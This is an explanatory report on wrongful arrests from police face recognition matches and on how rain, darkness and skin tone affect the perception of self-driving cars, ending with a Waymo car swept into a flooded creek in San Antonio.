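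In Detroit's third known case, in February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run video from a petrol station through face recognition software, which returned a mugshot of her from eight years earlier. Police used that photo even though they had access to her current driving licence, according to the Columbus Free Press. The victim picked her from a line-up. Woodruff spent 10 or 11 hours in jail and had to post a $100,000 bond, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later. The woman who took part in the carjacking had not been visibly pregnant, so asking the victim about this could have exposed the error before the arrest.

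Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, in February 2019 after an officer compared pictures and agreed with the software's match. They did not use a line-up. Reisman recounts that the man they were looking for had lost a shoe while fleeing and had left fingerprints and DNA. Police did not wait for the laboratory results, which would have pointed to someone else. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles away at the time of the crime.

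New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is also Black, in April 2025. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. An eyewitness had identified him after the face match. Karen Newirth, a lawyer who specialises in eyewitness cases, said that adding a witness to a face match "compounds the problem" (People of Color in Tech, 2025). The police could have taken his height and weight into account, but the software could not, because a cropped picture of a face doesn't show them.

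None of these arrests came with a technical investigation that could show whether dark skin caused the match. The image matched to Robert Williams was poor and the photograph of Woodruff was old, and either fault can produce a wrong match for a person of any race. To find the cause, investigators would have to repeat each search with the original software and database, then vary the lighting, the age of the photograph and the match threshold.

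### When the search image shows someone else

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives in September 2026. She had spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in a state she says she had never visited. The thief had used a fake identity card, and an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through software from Clearview AI, a company that collects pictures of faces from the internet. The software returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

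The photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. In March 2026, Fargo's police chief said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched with the surveillance pictures (MPR News, 2026). West Fargo police had declined to seek charges on the same match because nothing else supported it. Lipps says she looks different from the woman on the cameras, who lacked her neck tattoo. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve 2025, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee. Part of her detention in Tennessee was also for alleged probation violations in an unrelated case.

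Press accounts of the lawsuit do not give Lipps's race. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her argument that the detective had no evidence against her besides the face match. It would therefore be wrong to present her case as one about dark skin.

Even a correct face match can lead police to the wrong person. In October 2026, Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* described how a sex offender had copied two photographs from a stranger's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a face recognition search on the photographs, identified the stranger and arrested him. He was a supermarket assistant manager with two children, and a court ordered him to live apart from them. Better face recognition could not have prevented the arrest, because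 the software had correctly matched the photographs to the man they showed.

### Shops, banks and casinos

A shop doesn't need a warrant to follow a customer or order them to leave. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. After wrong matches, staff confronted innocent customers, threw some of them out, and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The wrong matches were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

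The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the chain had used poor images, had not tested the system's accuracy and had not trained its staff properly. It also alleged that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black or Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The difference between neighbourhoods is weaker evidence of an effect of skin tone than a test of one algorithm on matched photographs would be, because the shops may also have differed in their cameras, watchlists and staff.

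When a company passes a face match to the police, they may not receive warnings about its reliability. After a series of frauds at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters sent a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler say that she spent six months in jail.

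In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his own name and photograph, but a police officer arrested him, suspecting that someone at the licensing agency was part of a conspiracy. The officer has since testified that the arrest needed corroboration and had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A former guard at the casino has sworn that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were wrong, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Even an error rate of 10% would be far too high to justify an arrest without checking the visitor's licence.

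### What counts as corroboration?

Police policies and software companies generally describe a match as a lead that officers must corroborate. Jacksonville Beach had a written order of this kind when its officers obtained the warrant for Dillon, but the order did not specify what evidence would be enough. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that such warnings can fail even when police follow them, because the usual next step is a line-up, which the match has already distorted.

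Detroit settled with Robert Williams in 2024 and paid him $300,000, as White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Under the settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime, such as a phone record that places them at the scene. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which Detroit police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Indiana has passed a law with a similar restriction on arrests.

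Woodruff's lawsuit failed. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy found her arrest troubling, but ruled that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest. The victim had picked Woodruff from the line-up, and the officer did not immediately know of anything ruling her out as an accomplice. Levy also wrote that face searches may be "fundamentally unreliable", because of flaws in the technology and mistakes by its operators. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes that passage in an Ohio case, in which a detective told a judge only that police had "received an identification" and did not mention the software.

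A federal judge in Kentucky went further in November 2026. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque in Florence, Kentucky, and the bank's cameras recorded an unobstructed view of his face. Face recognition software linked the image to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Black man living in Nebraska. According to the fullest account of the case, Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the two men had different head shapes, features and complexions. The detective swore that he had found Osorio with "investigative tools" and that the pictures matched. Police in Florida arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

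Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He compared blindly trusting face recognition to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. He also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they have violated a clearly established right. Meredith had not yet heard any evidence, so he had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. The detective denies wrongdoing and could still win.

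The Kentucky ruling would not have prevented most of the Detroit arrests, because police there had a line-up as well as a face match. The table compares Detroit's stricter rule with a ban on arrests based on a face match alone.

| Person arrested | What police had besides the match | Would a ban on uncorroborated matches have stopped the arrest? | Would Detroit's rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
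| Robert Williams | Photo line-up | Probably not | Yes |
| Porcha Woodruff | Photo line-up | No, on Judge Levy's reasoning | Yes |
| Robert Dillon | Photo line-up | Probably not | Yes |
| Trevis Williams | Eyewitness identification | Probably not | Yes, if the identification came from a line-up built on the match |
| Nijeer Parks | An officer's comparison of pictures | Yes, on Judge Meredith's reasoning | Yes |
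| Alain Osorio | A detective's comparison of pictures | Yes, on the facts he alleges | Yes |
| Angela Lipps | Nothing, according to her complaint | Yes | Yes |

A rule works only if police follow it and tell the judge where a name came from. Florence already had a policy against treating a match as probable cause. Defendants also cannot challenge a face search they do not know about. Miami police ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, and fewer than 7% of defendants learned that police had used the technology, according to the AI Incident Database, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation.

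### Britain's stricter threshold

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software behind the Police National Database returned more wrong candidates for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the difference between groups. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

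Under the stricter setting, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The council said the change had badly reduced the technology's operational effectiveness.

These figures count wrong candidates as well as right ones, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's later test, 99.0% of searches found the right person at a threshold of 0.80, and 91.9% still did at 0.90. Police footage is often much worse than the test photographs, so forces may have lost a larger share of genuine matches. To find out, they would need to follow up a sample of the candidates who appeared only at the lower threshold and count how many were the person in the picture.

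The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the laboratory's new results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in the UK, had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing and asked the Home Office to clarify the matter urgently. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It planned to test the algorithm in early 2026 and expected to start using it that year. Until then, the old software stayed in use. The Home Office also said trained officers review every result before police take further action.

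By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That may mean officers' checks work better than those in the American cases, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because a search returned the wrong person. Live cameras have led to at least one disputed stop, in which London police detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for what he says was 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

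### How much is due to unequal error rates?

By August 2023, six Americans were known to have alleged a wrongful arrest over a face match, and all six were Black, according to Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit*. A year later, six of the seven known were Black, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 cases and said most of the people were Black, without giving a number. At least two of them, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, are white.

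These proportions cannot reveal how unequal the software's error rates are. Let p be the share of face searches in which police are looking for a Black person, and let R be how many times as likely such a search is to end in a wrongful arrest as a search for anyone else. If wrong candidates are of the same race as the person sought, the expected share of Black people among those wrongly arrested is

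pR / (pR + 1 − p)

Six of every seven cases would involve Black people if p were one half and R were 6, or if p were six-sevenths and R were 1 (no difference). Three of the first seven cases came from Detroit, where most residents are Black, so p there was probably high. R also measures more than the software's errors, because it would rise if officers were quicker to arrest a Black candidate than a white one on the same evidence.

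The known cases are also a small and uneven sample. Most became public because someone sued or spoke to a reporter. Osorio does not appear on the ACLU's April list, although police had arrested him more than a year earlier. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in New York, says it has found seven wrongful arrests linked to face recognition there over five years.

Supporters say the technology has been vital in solving killings, finding missing people and rescuing human trafficking victims, Fortune (2023) reported. Miami's 2,500 searches contributed to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Those are real benefits if the convictions were sound and police would not have found the offenders otherwise, but the totals don't show either. Police also say the software was not at fault in the wrongful arrests. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's system told WUWF that face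 recognition results "are never matches" and that officers must establish probable cause independently.

The individual cases mostly support that answer, though it does not excuse the police. Equal error rates would not have protected Dillon or Kimberlee Williams, and might not have protected the Black people police arrested using poor images or old photographs. Requiring independent evidence would probably have prevented nearly all of the arrests, including those of Black people. Police procedure therefore accounts for more of the harm from wrongful arrests than unequal error rates do.

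Unequal error rates still affect who comes under suspicion. If the software wrongly lists Black people more often, more of them will have to explain themselves to a detective, even if police never arrest anyone without good evidence. The difference matters most where people act on an alert within seconds, as at Rite Aid or beside a police camera, because they have no time to look for other evidence. In those settings, a more accurate algorithm and a stricter threshold would prevent more harm than any rule about warrants.

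## What do rain and poor light do to a self-driving car's perception?

A self-driving car perceives the road through cameras, usually radar, and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Rain weakens or distorts the signal from each sensor, and darkness leaves cameras with too little light. The neural networks that interpret the signals can lose further accuracy because the degraded signals do not resemble their training data. On one large set of recordings, a network that used lidar scored 42% lower in rain than in good weather, and one that used radar scored 16% lower, though harder scenes probably caused part of both drops.

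### Cameras in rain and darkness

A raindrop on the lens or windscreen bends light like a small lens. It is too close for the camera to focus on, so it smears whatever is behind it. Seen from 5 cm away, a drop 3 mm wide covers the same angle as an object 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres, enough to hide a pedestrian.

Keeping the lens clear can recover some of the lost detections. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a device that uses air pressure to reduce the effect of rain on a vehicle's camera. Without rain, a neural network detected a pedestrian 100% of the time. In rain under dense cloud, the same network detected the pedestrian 8.3% of the time without the device and 41.6% with it, so the device recovered about a third of the loss. This was one small experiment, and a detection counted only if the network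 found the pedestrian in three consecutive frames, so one missed frame could turn a success into a failure.

Rain in the air scatters light, so the camera receives less light from distant objects and more stray light from the sky. This makes dark objects look paler and edges fainter. A dry road scatters light in every direction, but a film of water acts partly as a mirror. Reflections of the sky, traffic lights and other vehicles can hide lane markings or add upside-down copies of objects to the picture.

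At night, a wet road reflects the car's own headlights forwards, away from its camera, and reflects oncoming headlights towards it. The camera also needs a longer exposure or more amplification in the dark. In a thirtieth of a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 cm, so nearby objects blur during an exposure of that length. Amplification makes the sensor's random variation more visible, as it does in under-exposed pictures of faces.

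### Lidar in rain

Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their echoes. It provides its own light, so darkness does not affect it, but each pulse has to cross the rain twice. The share of the light that survives the journey is

exp(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the rain removes light per metre. Suppose that α is 0.005 per metre, a value chosen only for illustration. For an object 100 metres away, the share is exp(−2 × 0.005 × 100) = exp(−1), or 37%. Daylight travelling from the object to a camera crosses the same rain once, so 61% of it would survive.

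The loss shortens the lidar's range. Even in clear air, the echo from a surface wider than the beam weakens with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect such a surface at 200 metres in clear air could detect it only up to about 113 metres in this rain.

Wet surfaces weaken the echo further, because the film of water reflects much of the pulse away from the car. A pulse can also bounce off a puddle, hit another vehicle and return by the same route, which makes the vehicle appear to be below the road. Raindrops near the sensor also produce echoes, which appear as points in empty air. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists these false echoes, along with attenuation and fewer points on real objects, among the main reasons lidar detection gets worse in bad weather. Software can delete isolated points, but a distant pedestrian may also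 produce only a few points, so a strict filter may delete the pedestrian too.

### What radar gains and loses

Car radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long, thousands of times longer than the light waves in lidar. Most raindrops are smaller than these radio waves, so they block less of the radar signal than of a laser pulse. Radar also works in the dark and measures an object's speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes that radar is generally more robust than cameras and lidar but still suffers from scattering, false echoes and loss of signal in rain.

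The long waves also limit the detail radar can resolve. The smallest angle between two objects that an antenna can tell apart is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a wavelength of 4 mm and an antenna 10 cm wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian standing next to a parked car can therefore merge with it into one echo. If the pedestrian is walking, the difference in speed helps to separate them. Radar cannot read lane markings, road signs or the colour of a traffic light, so a car relying on it in heavy rain still lacks information it needs.

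### Why a network misses what a person can see

A person can often still recognise everything that matters in a picture taken in rain, but a network may fail to. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) showed in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that adding snow to a photograph could make a standard detector miss objects that people could see clearly.

A detector is a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The car's software ignores boxes whose score is too low. If few or no training images show rain, gradient descent makes the score depend on whatever patterns indicate a pedestrian in clear weather, including fine edges and textures. Raindrops blur some of those patterns, and streaks of rain add new edges. The score might then fall from 0.9 to 0.4 even though the person's outline is still visible.

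Michaelis and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They found that how much a distortion changed an image was a poor guide to how much it hurt the detector's accuracy. Fog changes almost every pixel but leaves local patterns largely intact. Impulse noise corrupts only scattered pixels but drastically lowered accuracy. Across all the distortions, the detector even did slightly better when the image changed more overall.

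### From artificial distortions to real weather

The same study measured how much accuracy detectors lose. It used average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true box. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

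Michaelis and colleagues trained the object detector Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in good conditions. They tested it on ordinary Cityscapes images and on copies with 15 kinds of distortion, each at five levels of severity. Average precision (AP) fell from 36.4 on the ordinary images to 12.2 on the distorted copies. The distortions included camera noise, blur and digital faults, but not rain, so the drop doesn't measure rain's effect.

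Their other tests came closer to driving conditions:

| Training images | Test images | AP in training conditions | AP in test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Labelled "rainy" | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| Clear weather | Labelled "snowy" | 27.8 | 23.6 |
| Daytime | Night | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Good conditions | Lightest simulated fog | 36.4 | 30.2 |
| Good conditions | Thickest simulated fog | 36.4 | 18.7 |

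The first row does not show that rain is harmless, because the rainy images often showed only a wet road with no rain falling. They came from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Night was a more serious test, and the detector lost more than a quarter of its score.

A second copy of the detector also trained on street photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which makes fine texture a less reliable clue. Neither copy trained on fog, but on the same images in the thickest fog, the second copy's AP was 26.2 and the original's was 18.7. Because the images were the same, at least two-fifths of the original's loss came from what it had learned, not from information hidden by the fog.

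In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected real bad-weather images for a similar purpose. They drove around Switzerland and selected 4,006 pictures taken in fog, darkness, rain and snow, including 1,000 in rain. They then drove the same routes on clear days and used satellite positioning to pair each picture with one of the same scene in good conditions.

The task was to label every pixel as road, person, car or one of 16 other classes. A network trained on Cityscapes had an average IoU over the classes of 38.0 out of 100 across the four conditions together. It scored 71.2 on cars and 43.1 on people. Networks needed labelled bad-weather images to reach high accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of such images in training caused much of the loss of accuracy.

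The paired pictures also let annotators mark where the camera had lost information. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather picture. They then consulted the clear picture and the original video, filled in or corrected labels, and marked the affected areas as unclear. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average, which helps explain why such data were scarce. BDD100K had only 213 rainy images labelled in this detail, and Sakaridis and colleagues considered its labels unreliable.

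The choice of detector can matter as much as the weather. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs, including 277 rainy and 3,800 dry ones. On average, the detectors missed 17.9% of adults in dry weather and 29.1% in rain. Faster R-CNN, designed to find many kinds of object, missed 4.4% in dry weather and 4.9% in rain. MGAN, built specifically for pedestrians, missed 26.5% in dry weather and 53.0% in rain. Most of the people MGAN missed in rain were visible enough for Faster R-CNN to find.

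Faster R-CNN handled rain worse in some parts of the data than in others. In the part with skin-tone labels, its miss rate for light-skinned people rose from 4.6% in dry weather to 15.3% in rain. The dry and rainy photographs showed different streets, so some of the increase may not be due to rain.

### Recent tests in rain

Researchers cannot schedule real rain or repeat it with the same traffic, so some use simulations. *GSRAIN* (2026) added rain of up to 13 mm an hour to three-dimensional reconstructions of street scenes. The detector YOLOv10n labeled a nearby truck as a car, and its confidence score for the wrong label rose as the rain grew heavier. A car's software cannot catch such an error by discarding low-confidence detections. In a simulated drive in which another vehicle cut in, collisions occurred at 8.5 and 12.0 mm of rain an hour. These results show how a perception error could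 lead to a crash, but not how often that happens on real roads.

The 2026 study *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* compared example pictures from clear days, fog, rain and night. In rain, the detector still identified nearby vehicles but detected fewer objects than in clear weather or fog. Its results were least stable at night.

The most informative recent figures come from K-Radar, a dataset recorded with cameras, lidar and radar in many kinds of weather. It has 58 sequences and about 35,000 samples, according to *RAF* (2026). A comparison in *RADE-Net* (2026) gives AP for locating cars in three dimensions:

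| Network | Sensors | Normal | Overcast | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 69.6 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| TED-S | Lidar | 74.3 | 68.8 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| TED-M | Camera and lidar | 77.2 | 69.7 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 36.3 |
| EchoFusion | Camera and radar | 51.5 | 65.4 | 43.2 | 14.2 | 40.2 |
| DPFT | Camera and radar | 55.7 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
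| RTNH | Radar | 49.9 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 |

Voxel-RCNN, which uses lidar, scored 42% lower in rain than in normal weather, while RTNH, which uses radar, scored only 16% lower. The physics gives reason to expect such a gap, but some of it may come from differences between the scenes. Clouds do not block laser pulses between a car and the vehicle ahead, yet Voxel-RCNN scored 12 points lower under an overcast sky than in normal weather, while RTNH scored 7 points higher. Compared with overcast weather, scores in rain were 32% lower for Voxel-RCNN, 22% lower for TED-S, the other lidar network, and 26% lower for RTNH. On this baseline, radar no longer has a clear advantage in rain, but it still has one in heavy snow, where both lidar networks lost 47% and RTNH lost 22%.

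Lidar also started from a much higher score, and the two lidar networks still did better than the radar network, RTNH, in rain. Radar's performance was steadier, but it became the better single sensor only in weather worse than rain.

K-Radar's training set includes bad weather, so a lack of rainy examples probably does not explain all of these losses. Some of the rest may come from information the sensors failed to record. To find out how much, researchers would have to record the same parked cars from the same positions in dry and wet weather.

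### When combining sensors helps

Engineers combine different types of sensors, a technique called sensor fusion, because each type has different weaknesses. A camera can identify a traffic light, lidar can measure the shape of an object, and radar can detect a moving vehicle through spray. Some systems let each sensor produce its own list of objects and then merge the lists. Others feed features from all the sensors into one network, which learns how to combine them.

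The benefit of using two sensors depends on whether they fail at different times. If a camera and a lidar each miss 40% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 16% of the time. Heavy rain makes them fail together. If each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in light rain and 70% in heavy rain, and half the pedestrians appear in each condition, each sensor still misses 40% overall, but both miss the same pedestrian 25% of the time.

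Adding a camera to lidar may help less in bad weather. TED-S uses only lidar, and TED-M, a network from the same family, adds a camera. TED-M scored 2.9 points higher than TED-S in normal weather and 0.7 points higher in rain, but 0.4 points lower in heavy snow. *RAF* gives a likely reason. In 9 of K-Radar's 58 sequences, snow, rain or fog hides the whole camera image and no objects are visible. In 28 others, it hides part of the image.

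Combining sensors can also work worse than using one alone if one signal is damaged. In sleet, EchoFusion scored 14.2 with a camera and radar, while RTNH scored 41.5 with radar alone. They are different networks, so the camera may not be the only reason for the gap. DPFT also uses a camera and radar but scored 51.6, so having the right sensors doesn't guarantee a good result.

The way a network learns to combine its sensors may add to the problem. In good weather, lidar gives such accurate positions that the network may learn little from radar. This would be a form of gradient starvation, in which one strong feature keeps a network from learning weaker ones. When rain degrades the lidar signal, the network may be unable to make full use of the radar. The K-Radar comparison does not test this explanation.

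*RAF* weights each sensor by an estimate of its current reliability, so a network can rely less on a blocked camera and more on the radar. But the estimate must be right, and if all the sensors are degraded, weighting can't recover information that none of them recorded. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, combining a camera with lidar often gives only limited protection once the lidar data are badly corrupted, which is one reason to add radar.

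A car that brakes whenever any one sensor registers an obstacle will miss fewer pedestrians, but it will also brake for reflections and raindrops. Requiring two sensors to register the obstacle prevents many of these false alarms, but the car will then miss some pedestrians that only one sensor detects.

### Braking and lane-keeping in production cars

In October 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) reported a test of driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021) reproduces the announcement. These systems only assist a human driver, but they depend on sensors similar to those in self-driving cars.

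AAA simulated rain by using a pump in the cargo area to spray the whole windscreen from a nozzle above it, as CarPro's *aaa heavy rain affects vehicle safety systems* explains. With automatic emergency braking switched on, the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% of runs at 35 mph, according to FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*. In a separate test of lane-keeping assistance, the cars strayed outside the lane markings 69% of the time.

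Water on the glass in front of the camera probably caused the collisions. The water did not reach the road or the tyres, so longer stopping distances on a wet surface, reflections from a wet road and rain between the two vehicles cannot explain them. Crawford County Now reported that a windscreen stamped with insects, dirt and water made only minor differences and did not harm performance, so a heavy, moving film of water seems much harder for these systems than a moderately dirty windscreen.

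Speed makes a late detection more dangerous. At 35 mph, a car needs almost twice the braking distance that it needs at 25 mph. If water delays detection by half a second, the faster car also travels 7.8 metres during that delay, compared with 5.6 metres for the slower one.

AAA's figures may understate the effect of a storm, which would also wet the road and weaken the signal between the cars. They may overstate the effect of ordinary rain, if the nozzle put more water on the glass than ordinary rain does. We also can't tell from them whether the camera images lacked the information needed to find the stopped vehicle or the system failed to recognize it. That would require checking whether a person, or a better network, could find the vehicle in the same images.

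The recordings in *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) address some of these problems. Researchers produced rain of 64 mm an hour over a test track in Virginia and photographed a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres. The scenario imitated situations that call for collision warnings and emergency braking. The 1,231 images cover dry daylight, rainy daylight, and rainy night with and without streetlights, so researchers can test a detector on the same two objects with and without rain. However, none of the images were taken on a dry night, so they cannot show whether rain does more harm in darkness than by day. They also do not test whether a production car would stop.

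### Do detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often?

Dark skin can contrast less with a dark background, and driving datasets often contain fewer dark-skinned people than light-skinned ones. Either could make a detector miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often. But clothing covers most of a pedestrian's body, so there is less reason to expect a large gap than in face recognition.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) drew attention to the question with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They divided pedestrians in BDD100K photographs into lighter- and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, as *Gender Shades* had. They labelled only people who filled at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators could not consistently judge the skin tone of smaller figures. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the main test set.

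Eight versions of two detectors had an average AP of 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.75 to count as correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 92.0 and 91.4. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct only at the lower threshold. The detectors therefore found people in both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box may put a pedestrian slightly out of position, which is far less dangerous than missing the person.

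The gap remained after Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from the test, so occlusion did not explain it. Poor light did not seem to explain it either. At night, one detector had a higher AP for darker-skinned people (53.2) than for lighter-skinned people (41.7) under the stricter standard, though only 15 darker-skinned people appeared in the night images.

The BDD100K training images contained about 3.5 times as many labelled lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones. Tripling the weight of darker-skinned people in training raised AP for both groups and narrowed the gap between them from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Under-representation may have contributed to the gap, but this change is too small compared with the variation between training runs to establish that.

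Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They calculated that the score for 100 darker-skinned people could be off by as much as 17 points, more than the 11-point gap they found. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They argued that the pattern was still credible because it recurred across models and in the larger training set. Li and colleagues pointed out that the study used only one dataset.

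Li and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about skin tone in different versions of their paper. They tested eight detectors and measured the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians for whom the detector drew no box with an IoU above 0.5. Their skin-tone labels also came from BDD100K, so the study added new detectors but no new set of people with known skin tone.

| Average miss rate | Early version, light skin | Early version, dark skin | October 2024 version, light skin | October 2024 version, dark skin |
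|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 31.05% | 38.58% | 30.15% | 29.71% |
| Night images | 48.29% | 57.97% | 47.17% | 44.01% |

The early version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people significantly more often and that low light widened the gap. In the later version, the overall gap almost disappeared. At night, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

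Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original gap. In the early version, YOLOX missed 8.1% of light-skinned people and 38.8% of dark-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 10.8% and 38.8%. Without these two, the average miss rates were 38.3% for light-skinned people and 38.5% for dark-skinned people. The later version shows no such bias in either detector. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned people and 3.5% of dark-skinned people. Anyone who cites the early gap of 7.5 percentage points as evidence that self-driving cars endanger dark-skinned pedestrians is relying on a result the paper no longer reports.

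Rain did not produce a clear gap either. In the later version, the average miss rates in rain were 45.7% for light-skinned people and 44.9% for dark-skinned people, compared with 25.5% and 25.9% in dry weather. But the percentages imply that only 37 dark-skinned and 124 light-skinned people appeared in the rainy images. If a detector missed half of each group, the difference in miss rates would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a serious gap in rain could have gone unnoticed.

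The evidence for a gap between adults and children is much stronger. In dry weather, the detectors missed 39.2% of children and 17.9% of adults. Children take up fewer pixels, and small objects are harder to detect. The gap was about as large in rain, though the rainy images contained very few children.

Both studies ran research detectors on stored photographs and did not test a deployed vehicle, which may also have lidar and radar and can use many frames to determine whether to brake. To measure the risk to dark-skinned pedestrians, researchers would need to test the complete vehicle with dummies that differ only in skin tone, by day and night, in dry and wet weather.

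## Which self-driving cars have failed in rain, and what went wrong?

The best-documented failures of self-driving cars in wet weather involve floodwater on the road, not rain on the sensors. The cars were driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Teslas using driver-assistance software have also crashed when their cameras had poor visibility, but US regulators link those crashes to glare, fog and dust rather than rain.

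### A car swept away in San Antonio

Waymo started operating in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On 4 April, one of its empty cars got stuck in high water at an intersection and had to be pulled out (WPXI, *Recall alert*, 2026). On 20 April, when the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain (KSAT, *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road*, 2026), another empty car drove into floodwater. The current carried the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Nobody was hurt.

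Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". More generally, Waymo wrote that its cars on faster roads "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

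On this account, the car detected the water despite the rain but responded to it wrongly. The record best supports this explanation, which does not require overfitting or a shortcut.

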